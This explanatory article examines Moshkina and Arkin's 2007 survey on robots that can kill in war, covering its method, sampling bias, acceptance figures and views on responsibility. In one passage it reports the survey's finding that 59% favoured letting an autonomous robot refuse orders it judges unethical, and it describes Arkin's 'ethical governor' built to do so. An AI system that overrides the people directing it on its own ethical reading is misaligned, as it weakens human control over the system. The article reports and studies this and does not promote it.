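# Moshkina and Arkin's 2007 survey on lethal autonomous robots

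## What was the survey, and who answered it?

In 2007 Lilia Moshkina and Ronald Arkin, roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, ran an online survey about robots that can kill in war. They put the same questions to robotics researchers, people with military experience, policymakers and members of the general public, and received 430 usable responses. They asked where such robots would be acceptable, what rules should apply to them and who should be responsible for their mistakes. The US Army Research Office funded the work.

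Moshkina and Arkin published the results for all four groups in a long technical report, *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (2007). They published the robotics researchers' answers separately in a conference paper, *Lethality and Autonomous Systems: The Roboticist Demographic* (2008). There they wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first formal survey of its kind. Arkin summarized the findings in the project's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), and devoted a chapter of his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) to public opinion. All these publications use the same set of answers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

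### The Army project

The survey was the first task of a three-year project called "An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment". In an interview for Italy's Fondazione Giannino Bassetti, Arkin traced the idea partly to a workshop on robot ethics in San Remo and partly to a video of an Apache helicopter firing on suspected insurgents. No robot took part in the attack, but one could have, and Arkin thought the end of it came close to breaching the Geneva Conventions. Arkin later raised robot ethics while sitting on an Army review panel, whose members encouraged a proposal. The grant was $290,000, according to an interview in *Military History* magazine that HistoryNet republished.

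The project had two tasks. One, titled "What is acceptable?", was the survey. The other, "What can be done?", was an attempt to build an "artificial conscience", software that would keep a robot's use of force within the laws of war (the international rules on conduct in war, such as the Geneva Conventions).

Armed machines were by then in the field or close to it. Moshkina and Arkin pointed to Iraq and Afghanistan, the Israeli-Palestinian border and the Korean Demilitarized Zone. Their references cover SWORDS, a small tracked vehicle that can carry a machine gun; the MQ-9 Reaper drone; the robotic guns and missiles that Israel wanted for guarding Gaza; and a robotic sentry for the Korean border. Accounts differ on how far SWORDS had got. Blech (2007) wrote in *Attack of the Killer Robots*, published in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, that robot warriors had already seen action in Iraq.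 Sharkey (2012) wrote that three armed units arrived there in June 2007 and, as far as it was possible to tell, never went into action. Arkin told the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti that the robots then fighting in Iraq were under human control. Most respondents therefore had to imagine a robot that decides for itself whether to kill.

Arkin also brought to the project the thesis that robots could "ultimately be more humane than human beings in military situations". He and Moshkina proposed this in *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, a June 2007 conference paper, and coined the word "humane-oids" for robots with ethical rules built in. Their starting point was that soldiers often break the rules of war, as at Abu Ghraib and Haditha in Iraq. Arkin added in the *Military History* interview that emotion and the "fog of war" cloud soldiers' judgment, and that robots lack the same survival instinct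 and can sacrifice themselves. He told the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti that recent reports on the mental health and ethics of troops in Iraq set a "relatively low bar".

The argument compares present-day soldiers with robots that might one day exist, and Arkin openly said that his claim was about the future, not 2008. No opinion poll could test it. In the June paper, Arkin and Moshkina said they were deliberately taking no formal position on whether lethal autonomous robots were appropriate. The argument matters here because some respondents had probably read it in the press before they answered.

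### The questionnaire

The survey's main comparison was between a human soldier, a robot as an extension of a soldier, and an autonomous robot. Moshkina and Arkin called this variable the "level of autonomy". They wanted to know whether people's acceptance depends on who or what has authority over the decision to kill.

Arkin and Moshkina defined the terms for respondents. A robot of any sort was an automated machine or vehicle "capable of independent perception, reasoning and action". A robot acting as an extension of a soldier was "under the direct authority of a human", including over the use of lethal force. An autonomous robot needed no person directly involved "except for high-level mission tasking", and could decide to use lethal force without anyone authorizing it at the time.

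These definitions are clear, but they leave out many intermediate cases. A robot that selects a target and waits for a soldier's approval is an extension of the soldier, but one that fires unless a supervisor stops it doesn't fit either definition well. Arkin told the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti that the notion of a human in the loop is "a slippery thing", since autonomy comes in degrees. Respondents had no way to say they would accept an intermediate arrangement.

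The questionnaire had 45 numbered questions in three parts. In the short first part, Moshkina and Arkin asked what people already knew about robots and how they felt about soldiers and robots killing in war. They put these questions before the definitions so that the wording of the definitions would not influence the answers. The main part, questions 6 to 22, covered acceptable uses, ethical standards, blame for lethal errors, benefits and concerns, whether robots would make wars easier to start, and whether emotions would be useful to a military robot. The definitions appeared at the top of every page of this part. The last part covered age, gender, schooling, the region where the respondent grew up, experience of robotics research, policymaking and the military, attitudes to technology and war, and spirituality. The questionnaire ended with an open question for any other comments.

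Most of the main questions used five-point scales, from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree" or from "Very Significantly" to "Not at All". Respondents could also choose "No Opinion/Don't Know", which the researchers generally treated as missing data. For the acceptance questions, they told respondents to suppose that robots would work within the rules that bind soldiers, so we can learn little from those answers about how people would regard robots that might break the law.

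The order of questions can affect the answers in a survey like this one. Someone who has just approved of a soldier in some job may approve of a robot to be consistent, and someone who has just rejected the robot may become stricter about the soldier. Moshkina and Arkin therefore wrote two versions and assigned people to them at random. In version A, the questions on the soldier came first, followed by those on the robot as an extension and then the autonomous robot. Version B reversed this order. Among the roboticists, they found no sign that the order mattered. The p-values were above 0.18 for the acceptance questions and above 0.06 for the questions on blame, where a p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if order had no effect. However, the robot as an extension came second in both versions, so they could not test the effect of putting it first.

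Before the launch, 20 people from all four groups took a pilot version, and the researchers interviewed some of them afterwards. The pilot revealed a number of minor problems, which Moshkina and Arkin fixed, and gave them a better estimate of how long the survey took.

### Recruitment and response

The researchers had no list of people to sample from and could not afford to mail questionnaires to a random selection. They avoided bulk e-mail for fear of being taken for spammers, so they advertised the survey instead. To reach roboticists, they used the newsletter and magazine of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, the main professional body in the field, along with handouts at three robotics events (ICRA, RSS and RoboCup), two robotics newsgroups, and the web pages of Arkin and the laboratory. To reach everyone else, they posted to other newsgroups and to discussion groups on sites such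 as MySpace and Yahoo, some of which had military ties. They also placed a notice with a military affinity group at Georgia Tech and gave handouts to the university's officer cadets. Press coverage in *The Economist*, *Der Spiegel*, *Military History* and on a BBC radio website also publicized the survey, as did Arkin's talks and conversations.

To take part, people had to fill in a short form, confirm they were at least 18 and wait for an e-mail with a personal link. The link made it harder to answer twice and kept automated programs out.

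A total of 634 people asked to take part this way. Sixteen of their addresses did not work, so 618 invitations arrived, and 504 people (82%) responded. The researchers also e-mailed 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon and got 13 responses (5%), bringing the total to 517. The technical report gives 27 October 2007 as the closing date, while Arkin put it a week earlier in the final report.

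The 82% covers only people who had already asked for the survey. Nobody knows how many readers of *The Economist* saw the notice and did not request it. The 5% is the only response rate in the ordinary sense, because the legislators were the only people the researchers chose and contacted by name.

Moshkina and Arkin kept 430 of the 517 responses and excluded the other 87, which lacked the information on experience needed to assign people to groups. Anyone who reported experience in robotics research counted as a roboticist, and the same rule applied to the military and policymaking, so one person could belong to several groups. Those who reported none of the three counted as the public. This gave 234 roboticists, 127 military respondents, 69 policymakers and 116 members of the public.

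### Whom the sample can stand for

Moshkina and Arkin described the typical respondent as an American or Western European man in his 20s or 30s who had higher education and considerable computer experience, and who liked technology and robots. Men made up 89% of the sample. People aged 21 to 30 made up 43%, and those aged 31 to 40 another 22%. Only 5% had no higher education, while 34% had finished a postgraduate degree. In all, 55% grew up in the United States. Most respondents had a positive view of technology (95%) and of robots (86%).

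The published percentages suggest that the public group, like the roboticists, was unrepresentative of the general public. Women were 11% of the roboticists and 11% of the whole sample, so they were also about 11% of everyone else. Even if every woman outside robotics belonged to the public group, women would make up only about a fifth of it. A similar calculation shows that more than three quarters of the people with no background in robotics research had a positive view of robots.

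The researchers acknowledged that the sample had coverage error, meaning that some of the people the survey was meant to describe had no chance of being asked. These were people without internet access and people who never came across the places where the notices ran. The researchers also acknowledged self-selection, since they had no control over who asked for a link. For these reasons, they presented most of the results as a broad picture and ran statistical tests only on the roboticists' responses.

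They justified that exception by arguing that practically all roboticists are online and that notices in the field's own newsletters and conferences had reached a significant portion of them. This deals reasonably well with coverage but not with self-selection, because roboticists who answered a notice may differ from those who saw it and didn't. The label "roboticist" is also loose, since a quarter of the group reported less than significant experience with robots. When the same person rates both a soldier and a robot, self-selection distorts the gap between the ratings only if volunteers see a larger or smaller difference between the two than other people do. It can more easily distort the share of roboticists who accept a given use, because that share depends directly on who chose to answer.

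The four groups also overlap. About 63 of the 234 roboticists (27%) had military experience, making up half of the 127 people in the military group. About 37 roboticists (16%) had policymaking experience, making up slightly more than half of the 69 policymakers. Of the 430 respondents, 116 were members of the public and 314 had at least one kind of experience. Of those 314, 80 were not roboticists. About 64 of the 80 had served in or worked with the military, so only about 16 were solely policymakers.

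At most 13 of the 69 policymakers were serving legislators whom the researchers had contacted. The e-mails to Georgia and Oregon brought 13 responses, and the number is lower if any of those respondents did not finish the survey. The other 56 or more reached the survey some other way, and the results do not specify what kind of policymaking experience they reported.

Overlap of this size tends to make disagreement between groups look smaller. If policymakers with no robotics background differed from roboticists by 20 points on some question, but policymakers who were also roboticists answered as other roboticists do, the published gap would be about 9 points.

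The small numbers of respondents add to the difficulty. If about half of a random sample of *n* people give an answer, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), which is 11.8 percentage points for 69 people and 9.1 for 116.

| Group | Respondents | Of whom also roboticists | Margin if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roboticists | 234 | all | ±6 points |
| Military | 127 | about 63 | ±9 points |
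| Policymakers | 69 | about 37 | ±12 points |
| Public | 116 | none | ±9 points |

The difference between two groups is less certain than either group's figure. The margin of error on the difference between policymakers and the public would be about 15 points. Even these margins are likely too small, because the formula covers only random sampling error and assumes that everyone in the population had a known chance of being picked. The respondents were volunteers recruited through magazines and newsgroups. Ten times as many volunteers from the same sources would cut the margins to about a third of their size but would not reduce any bias.

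Press coverage and Arkin's talks are a likely source of bias, because respondents who found the survey through them had already heard one side of the argument from the man running it. Blech's *Der Spiegel* article opened with the prospect of killing machines that have an artificial conscience and may disobey immoral orders, and one survey question was whether a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order. In a *Military History* interview, Arkin said that robots "can exercise better ethical judgment than human soldiers in the battlefield" and mentioned that a survey was under way. In September 2007, while the survey was still open, he also gave talks at three military and defense venues on how to build ethics into lethal robots.

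Strong opponents of robot weapons had as much reason to take the survey as enthusiasts did, and indifferent people are the most likely to be missing. *No Evil Robots*, a web page that urges roboticists to "just say no to robot weapons", links to the survey under the words "Have an opinion?". The page has news items from as late as November 2008, so it is hard to say whether the link sent anyone in time. Personal links let Moshkina and Arkin record which channel each respondent came from, but they did not publish a comparison of answers by channel, which would have shown whether *Der Spiegel* readers, say, differed from people who found the survey in a newsgroup.

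The other worry is that 87 people started the survey and did not finish it. About 37 of them (43%) stopped at the beginning of the main part, when they reached the questions about where soldiers and robots would be acceptable. About 21 more (24%) left right after the consent form, before answering anything. Only one person completed everything except the background questions. Moshkina and Arkin concluded that most of the 87 left because the subject made them uncomfortable, and that the survey's length was not a problem.

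That may be right, but a more ordinary explanation fits the evidence about as well. The page where most people gave up was also the first laborious one, with 18 separate ratings to make (six jobs for each of three entities) and 12 more on the next page. People who dislike filling in grids of ratings would quit at the same point, and either explanation is consistent with the fact that those who got through the ratings continued to the end. The people who left after the consent form had not yet seen a question that could make them uncomfortable, though the form may have told them enough about the subject to do so.

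If people quit because of discomfort, those who quit were probably more opposed to lethal robots than those who finished, and the published acceptance figures are somewhat too high. The possible error is limited. If half of the 430 accepted a particular use, and the 37 who stopped at the acceptance questions had all finished and rejected it, acceptance would fall from 50% to 46%. If all 87 who quit had finished and rejected it, acceptance would fall to 42%.

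## When did respondents accept robots that can kill?

Moshkina and Arkin asked about acceptable uses in two sets of questions. In the Roles questions, respondents rated how far they agreed that it was acceptable to use a human soldier, a robot as an extension of a soldier, and an autonomous robot in each of six jobs: crowd or mob control, sentry duty and perimeter surveillance, guarding prisoners, hostage rescue, reconnaissance, and direct combat. In the Situations questions, they rated whether it was acceptable for each of the three to "take human life", consistent with the laws of war, in four situations: open warfare and covert operations, each on foreign and on home territory.

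Acceptance, meaning the share of answers that were "Agree" or "Strongly Agree", fell as control passed from human to machine. Averaged over the six jobs, it was 85% for the soldier, 73% for the robot as an extension and 51% for the autonomous robot. Averaged over the four situations, it was 68%, 56% and 33%. Replacing the soldier with a robot under a soldier's authority lowered acceptance by 12 points in both cases, and removing that authority lowered it by another 22 or 23, so respondents objected more to letting a robot decide than to using one.

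Opinion on the autonomous robot was also more divided. More than a third of the answers in the Roles set rejected it, as did 56% in the Situations set, where "Strongly Disagree" was the most common answer.

### How the wording affected the answers

The survey asked respondents to suppose that robots obey the rules, but it worded this differently in each set. In the Roles set, the question about the autonomous robot specified that it was "operating under the same rules of engagement as for a human soldier". Rules of engagement are military orders that set when and how force may be used in a given operation. In the Situations set, the condition about the laws of war applied to all three entities. The answers therefore show how many people would accept a law-abiding robot, not how many thought anyone could build one. A respondent who thought such a robot impossible might have accepted the premise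 and agreed, or ignored it and disagreed.

The phrase about rules of engagement appeared only in the question on the autonomous robot, so it could have made that robot look better than the other two. It probably made little difference, because the gap between soldier and autonomous robot was 34 points in the Roles set and 35 in the Situations set, where the same condition applied to all three.

Acceptance was 17 or 18 points lower in the Situations set than in the Roles set for all three entities, including the soldier. Moshkina and Arkin suggested that the wording could explain the gap, since only the Situations questions mention taking human life. But the two sets also cover different activities. The Roles average includes reconnaissance, which need not involve killing anyone, while the Situations average includes covert operations, which respondents accepted less no matter who carried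 them out.

Comparing direct combat, from the Roles set, with open warfare, from the Situations set, is a fairer test because both plainly involve killing. Acceptance was 81% in direct combat and 77% in open warfare for the soldier, 68% and 63% for the robot as an extension, and 40% and 39% for the autonomous robot. For these roughly matched activities, acceptance was at most five points lower when the question explicitly mentioned killing. Most of the difference between the two sets seems to come from the particular roles and situations respondents were rating.

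Millar and Moon (2016) also argued, in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, that asking about soldiers, then a soldier's robot, then an autonomous robot could lead people to picture the autonomous robot as a kind of soldier. Only version A of the questionnaire used that order, and the order made no detectable difference among roboticists. Still, reversing the order in version B does not fully remove the problem, because all three questions were on the same page and the one about the autonomous robot mentioned a human soldier.

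The layout could also have made the answers differ more. Millar and Moon noted that when people get paired questions about different technologies, they may feel they should answer differently simply because the questions differ. Three nearly identical grids could easily have the same effect. Asking each person about only one of the three entities would have avoided most of this, but it would have required more respondents.

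The label may matter less. In an American poll described in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*, opinion hardly changed when the question referred to "lethal robots" instead of "robotic weapons".

### Jobs and situations

The averages hide large differences between jobs.

| Job | Soldier | Robot as an extension | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
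| Sentry | 88% | 87% | 73% |
| Hostage rescue | 92% | 74% | 41% |
| Direct combat | 81% | 68% | 40% |
| Prison guard | 79% | 63% | 40% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |
| Average | 85% | 73% | 51% |

Overall acceptance of autonomous robots was 51%, but respondents were not evenly split on any of the six jobs. Large majorities accepted an autonomous robot for reconnaissance and sentry duty, while acceptance for the other four jobs (41%, 40%, 40% and 30%) averaged about 38%. The overall figure depends on how many jobs of each kind the researchers listed. Without reconnaissance, it would have been 45%.

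Even the 73% for sentry duty may overstate support for a robot that shoots intruders. The questionnaire combined sentry duty and perimeter surveillance in one item, so some respondents may have imagined a machine that watches a fence and calls a guard.

Moshkina and Arkin suggested that robots are less acceptable in jobs where they might use force against noncombatants. The figures partly support this. Acceptance was about 50 points lower for the autonomous robot than for the soldier in hostage rescue and crowd control, where civilians are close by, and about 40 points lower in direct combat, where the targets are mainly enemy fighters. Because the gap is very large even in direct combat, the presence of civilians can explain only part of the reluctance. Doubts about skill may explain some of it too. Respondents accepted a soldier most readily for hostage rescue, and a robot can follow its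 rules of engagement and still be bad at the job.

In the Situations set, acceptance of killing by the autonomous robot was highest for open warfare on home territory (41%) and lowest for covert operations on home territory (22%). For soldiers in open warfare, acceptance rose from 72% on foreign territory to 83% on home territory. The rise was only about five points for the robot as an extension and three for the autonomous robot. Apparently, many people who would accept soldiers killing to defend their own country would not accept the same from a machine that decides for itself.

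### Differences between the four groups

The public was the least accepting group and policymakers were the most accepting.

| Group | Soldier, Roles | Autonomous robot, Roles | Soldier, Situations | Autonomous robot, Situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 80% | 43% | 64% | 25% |
| Roboticists | 86% | 53% | 65% | 31% |
| Military | 87% | 55% | 79% | 44% |
| Policymakers | 92% | 62% | 81% | 45% |

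The public and policymakers differed on autonomous robots by 19 points in the Roles set and 20 in the Situations set. Chance could easily produce a gap of about 15 points between random samples of this size. Both gaps are larger than that, though these respondents were volunteers, not random samples.

The groups disagreed mainly about killing in war, and much less about how far a robot differs from a soldier. Policymakers were 20 points more willing than the public to accept killing by robots, but they were also 17 points more willing to accept killing by human soldiers. In every group, acceptance in the Situations set was 34 to 39 points lower for the autonomous robot than for the soldier.

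Roboticists and the military group gave almost the same answers about autonomous robots in the Roles set, but their answers were 13 points apart in the Situations set, where the roboticists were closer to the public. Roboticists were not much more willing than other respondents to let robots kill.

### Upbringing, firearms and spirituality

For their statistical tests, Moshkina and Arkin scored the roboticists' answers from 1 for strong agreement to 5 for strong disagreement, so a lower mean indicates greater acceptance. In the Roles set, the means were 1.8 for the soldier, 2.1 for the robot as an extension and 2.8 for the autonomous robot. In the Situations set, they were 2.3, 2.7 and 3.5, so on average the roboticists leaned towards disagreement for the autonomous robot.

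The ranking had exceptions. For sentry duty, ratings of the soldier and the robot as an extension did not differ significantly. For reconnaissance, roboticists preferred the robot as an extension to the soldier and rated the soldier and the autonomous robot about equally.

The researchers used analysis of variance, a method that tests whether averages differ by more than the ordinary spread of answers would produce by chance. They compared roboticists by where they grew up, by experience with firearms and by spirituality:

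- **Upbringing.** Those raised in the United States were more accepting than those raised elsewhere, with means of 1.9 against 2.5 in the Roles set and 2.4 against 3.3 in the Situations set. The difference held for soldiers as well as for both kinds of robot.
- **Firearms.** Those with at least some experience of firearms were more accepting than those with little or none, by 2.1 to 2.3 for Roles and 2.4 to 3.3 for Situations. In the Roles set the effect held for both kinds of robot but not for the soldier.
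- **Spirituality.** The more spiritual or religious respondents were more accepting, by 2.1 to 2.3 for Roles and 2.5 to 3.1 for Situations. Taking the entities separately in the Roles set, the effect held only for the robot as an extension.

The summaries at the end of the technical report misreport the firearms result. They extend the effect in the Roles set to soldiers and limit the effect in the Situations set to robots, but the detailed results show the reverse.

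Running many tests also creates a risk of false positives. Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden Multiplicity in Exploratory Multiway ANOVA*, pointed out that a three-factor analysis contains seven tests: three for single factors, three for pairs and one for all three together. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Moshkina and Arkin ran six three-factor analyses on acceptance and reported no correction for multiple tests.

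Most of Moshkina and Arkin's findings would remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the seven tests in each analysis, which gives about 0.007. The gap between respondents raised in the United States and those raised elsewhere is about six times its standard error in both the Roles and Situations sets. In the Situations set, the p-values for firearms and spirituality are below 0.001. In the Roles set, the reported p-values for firearms and spirituality are just under 0.025 and 0.018, so neither result would pass.

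The causes of these differences are harder to identify because the researchers examined upbringing, firearms and spirituality one at a time, and the three may well be related. For instance, American roboticists may be more likely than others to have handled guns, and the comparisons by upbringing and by firearms experience gave identical means in the Situations set. Some of the apparent effect of firearms could therefore be due to growing up in the United States, or the other way round. Analyzing all three factors together might have separated their effects.

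### Benefits, concerns and the ease of starting wars

Later in the questionnaire, Moshkina and Arkin asked about the potential benefits of military robots that can kill people, and the matching concerns. The leading benefit was saving soldiers' lives, which 79% of respondents rated as significant or very significant. The leading concern was risking civilian lives, at 67%.

The survey asked about benefits and concerns in opposite pairs, and respondents could say yes to both. Risks to civilians concerned 67%, while 53% saw saving civilians as a benefit, so at least 20% must have given both answers. Holding both views is reasonable if the outcome depends on how armies use the robots. Respondents saw reduced psychological trauma to soldiers as a benefit (62%) far more often than they saw increased trauma as a concern (17%). They also chose lower cost (45% against 21%) and better battlefield outcomes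 (43% against 29%) more often than their opposites, and were almost evenly divided on friendly fire.

The technical report gives two figures for reduced trauma, 72% in one passage and 62% in the table and chart. The 62% must be right, because the total cannot exceed the highest figure for any of the four groups, which is the public's 66%.

When the researchers asked about danger to civilians, they did not tell respondents to assume that robots would follow the laws of war, and two thirds saw a significant danger. Some of those who accepted robots on that assumption may therefore have doubted that real ones would be safe. The evidence is indirect, since lawful attacks can also kill civilians and the question did not distinguish autonomous robots from those under a soldier's authority.

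In all, 69% of respondents thought that bringing military robots onto the battlefield would make wars easier or much easier to start, and only 5% thought it would make them harder to start. The share who answered easier or much easier was 74% among the public, 67% among roboticists, 62% in the military group and 61% among policymakers. Roboticists raised outside the United States were more convinced than those raised there that robots would make wars easier to start.

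Moshkina and Arkin linked this expectation to the robots' most widely recognized benefit, the hope of saving soldiers' lives. They suggested that leaders may be more willing to start a war if their country would lose fewer soldiers. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin later listed a lower threshold for entering war among the arguments against such weapons, though he believed there were good answers to it.

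### From acceptance to use

Moshkina and Arkin concluded from these answers that armies could use robots in jobs that involve less force, such as sentry duty and reconnaissance, but should avoid using them where force may be necessary, especially around civilians, as in crowd control and hostage rescue. In the paper on roboticists, they added that the concern about civilians suggested keeping robots out of areas with noncombatants. Arkin repeated the advice about jobs in the final report to the Army and wrote that the results would let the military "judiciously determine" the most effective and appropriate use of robotic weapons.

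Even if majority opinion should settle the matter, the advice does not fit the figures well, because it covers robots in general and respondents' answers depended on the kind of robot. A majority accepted the robot as an extension in all six jobs, including hostage rescue (74%), but accepted the autonomous robot in only two.

The researchers made a similar mistake about covert operations abroad, where 52% of respondents accepted a robot as an extension of the soldier, compared with 66% in open warfare on home territory. They suggested that covert operations might be the most favorable situation for introducing such a robot, because its acceptance was only seven points below the soldier's. The gap was small because fewer people accepted the soldier in that situation.

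One legal argument for letting opinion decide where armies use a weapon rests on the Martens Clause, a provision in treaties on the laws of war that refers to "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases existing law does not cover. Millar and Moon argued that the clause gives the public a say on autonomous weapons. If so, the relevant opinion is the general public's, which 116 volunteers cannot represent. Opinion is an even poorer guide to effectiveness, which depends on what the machines can do.

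Respondents accepted robots on the condition that they would follow the rules. In the essay on noncombatants, Arkin thought it possible that robots would obey the laws of war better than humans, "but not soon and not easily". The 73% support was for an imaginary law-abiding sentry, so an army deciding whether to deploy a particular robot would still need evidence of how that robot behaves.

Arkin's later recommendations did not follow the survey closely. Arkin (2015) proposed limiting lethal autonomous weapons to specialized missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and protecting the perimeter of a demilitarized zone. Only perimeter protection resembles a job for which most respondents accepted an autonomous robot. Clearing rooms and countering snipers are direct combat, for which 40% accepted one. Arkin chose these missions because he thought robots could meet moral standards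 in narrow, well-defined settings. That is a better reason than popularity, but it needs evidence from tests of robots.

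## What rules should bind such robots, and who is responsible for their errors?

When respondents judged acceptable uses, they had to assume that robots would follow the same rules as soldiers. Moshkina and Arkin then asked what those rules should be by listing four possible meanings of acting ethically in war. Respondents answered yes or no to each, once for a human soldier and once for an autonomous robot.

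| Acting ethically means following | Soldier | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | 95% | 84% |
| Rules of engagement | 83% | 76% |
| A military code of conduct | 81% | 70% |
| Additional moral standards | 77% | 60% |

Moshkina and Arkin suggested that support fell from one standard to the next because each was less specific than the last. Countries have written down and agreed on the laws of war, while additional moral standards are open to interpretation. Unwritten rules are hard to program, which may also be why the gap between soldier and robot was widest, at 18 points, for the additional standards.

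Of the respondents, 66% wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, 32% wanted the same standards and 2% wanted lower ones. This seems odd, given that fewer people had applied each of the four standards to robots than to soldiers. Moshkina and Arkin suggested that robots may need a somewhat different set of standards. The wording could also explain it. People who think a machine cannot act ethically might have answered no to all four, but the later question began "If robots could act ethically in warfare", so they could set that doubt aside.

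"Higher standards" could mean stricter rules or stricter obedience to the existing ones. Even if the project's artificial conscience kept a robot from ever breaking the existing rules, a respondent who wanted stricter rules would not be satisfied.

Support for higher standards was 70% among the public, 67% among roboticists, 62% among policymakers and 58% in the military group. Among roboticists, those raised outside the United States and those with little experience of firearms favored higher standards more strongly.

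### Refusing an order

Of all respondents, 59% agreed that an autonomous robot should be able to refuse a commander's order that "it interprets to be unethical", 25% disagreed, 10% were neutral and 6% had no opinion. Agreement was 65% among the public, 60% in the military group, 56% among roboticists and 49% among policymakers.

The published figures on this question conflict. Moshkina and Arkin's 2008 conference paper reports that 66% of roboticists agreed, but the table in their technical report shows 25% agreeing strongly and 31% agreeing, a total of 56%, or about 60% if people with no opinion are left out. The 56% figure is probably right, because it fits the average ratings published for roboticists raised in the United States and elsewhere. The technical report's text gives 66% as the public's figure, so the researchers may have copied the wrong group's number into the paper. One chart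 caption in the technical report also identifies the military as the group least likely to allow refusal, but the chart shows it was policymakers.

Moshkina and Arkin concluded that respondents thought it more important for a robot to behave ethically than to stay under human control, but the answers do not show this. Acceptance dropped for autonomous robots even when respondents could take ethical conduct for granted, which shows that they cared a good deal about control.

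A robot that can refuse an order to attack is less free to kill than one that obeys every order, so people who distrust such robots have good reason to want robots to have that ability. The differences between groups fit this explanation. The public was the least willing to accept autonomous robots and the most willing to let them refuse, while policymakers were the reverse. Roboticists raised in the United States and those with more experience of firearms were more accepting of robots but less willing to let them refuse. The military group is a partial exception because it was fairly favorable to both.

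Many respondents therefore probably saw refusal as one more safeguard. But the question did not specify the order, and a robot might also judge an order to cease fire unethical. Asking about that case separately would have better tested whether people put ethics above control. Asking whether a soldier should be able to refuse would also have helped, because some respondents may have applied their existing beliefs about soldiers to robots.

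Arkin's group designed its software to refuse unethical orders. Its central component, described in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016), is an "ethical governor" that checks each proposed use of force before the robot acts. It lets the robot fire only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one of the mission's rules of engagement requires it. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) says that a robot has an "unequivocal" right to refuse an unethical order. It bases this right on military law, quoting a US Air Force pamphlet which says that members of the armed forces must obey only lawful orders, and does not mention that 59% of the survey's respondents agreed robots should have it.

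The legal argument also covers less than the survey question did, because an order can be lawful and still seem unethical. Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* lists unlawful orders and immoral orders as separate cases in which a robot might refuse. A robot given only the laws of war and its rules of engagement could refuse only unlawful orders.

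Arkin, Wagner and Duncan described an override that would let the robot fire against the governor's decision if two people authorized it, ideally the operator and a superior. The system would report the override to higher authorities. Arkin and his colleagues added that it might be wise to leave this option out, so that the robot could err only by not firing. A single operator could always stop the robot from firing.

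### Who respondents blamed

Moshkina and Arkin next asked who could be responsible if a soldier or a robot "takes a human life in error". Respondents rated each party separately, so they could blame several at once. The table shows the share who considered each party significantly or very significantly responsible.

| Party | Soldier's error | Error by a robot as an extension | Autonomous robot's error |
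|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 86% | 89% (as the robot's controller) | Not offered |
| Higher-level military authorities | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Politicians | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| Robot designer | Not offered | 40% | 71% |
| Robot itself | Not offered | 18% | 41% |

The technical report's text gives 41% for the designer of a robot as an extension, but the detailed breakdown adds up to 40%. Another passage mistakenly swaps the soldier's 86% and 89%.

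Giving a soldier a robot clearly did not reduce the blame respondents placed on the soldier. They blamed a soldier controlling a robot three points more than a soldier acting alone, but that difference means little, and the roboticists' average ratings for the two cases were almost identical. Respondents seem to have regarded the robot as the soldier's weapon.

Blame for the designer was 31 points higher when the robot was autonomous than when it was an extension of the soldier, and blame for the robot itself more than doubled. Moshkina and Arkin took this to mean that the robot and its maker should bear more responsibility as control moves away from the soldier. That is plausible, but the list of parties that respondents rated also changed. The list for the robot as an extension included a soldier in direct control, which could have made the designer's part look minor, and the list for the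 autonomous robot did not. We can't tell how much of the 31-point rise is due to the robot's autonomy and how much to the missing soldier.

The designer of the soldier's rifle was not on the first list either, so the survey gives no baseline for how much people blame the makers of ordinary weapons. Only military authorities and politicians appeared on all three lists. Respondents blamed both groups 6 to 14 points more for the autonomous robot's errors than for errors in the other two cases.

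More seriously, the survey omits the person who sends an autonomous robot on its mission. Under its own definition, somebody has to set the mission, but respondents could blame that person only by counting them among the "higher-level military authorities", which would not obviously include a sergeant who launches the robot.

While 41% of respondents held an autonomous robot itself significantly or very significantly responsible, another 41% answered "Not at All". The two groups may have meant different things by "responsible". A machine can be responsible for a death in the way a faulty brake is, without being morally at fault. Arkin wrote elsewhere that philosophers associate autonomy with moral agency and free will, whereas roboticists use it to mean delegating decisions to a machine that a human has programmed. In the conference paper, Moshkina and Arkin found it somewhat surprising that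 roboticists blamed robots at all.

Policymakers and military respondents were less likely than the public to blame their own groups for an autonomous robot's errors. 46% of policymakers blamed politicians, compared with 61% of the public, and 71% of the military group blamed military authorities, compared with 79% of the public. Among roboticists, 71% blamed designers, the same share as in the whole sample. The differences from the public are only suggestive because the survey had so few policymakers and military respondents.

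### Sparrow's objection and the responsibility advisor

Most respondents could name someone to blame for an autonomous robot's errors, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that blaming anyone would be unfair. As Arkin and colleagues summarized his argument, the rules of just conduct in war require that someone be responsible for a possible war crime. The obvious candidate is the commanding officer, but holding the officer responsible for a fully autonomous robot's decisions would be unjust to both the officer and the victims. Sparrow concluded that using such robots is unethical.

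Arkin and colleagues also discussed a related argument by Andreas Matthias about machines that learn. If a machine changes its own behavior, its operator can no longer predict what it will do, and it seems unjust to hold people responsible for something they could not sufficiently control.

They first replied that armies already use weapons that apply lethal force with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun system, and that people do not generally consider these unethical. They made an exception for anti-personnel mines, but said the problem with mines is that they can't tell soldiers from civilians. This reply is fairly weak, because a weapon that reacts to a narrow set of triggers is much easier to predict than one that chooses its targets in a complicated setting.

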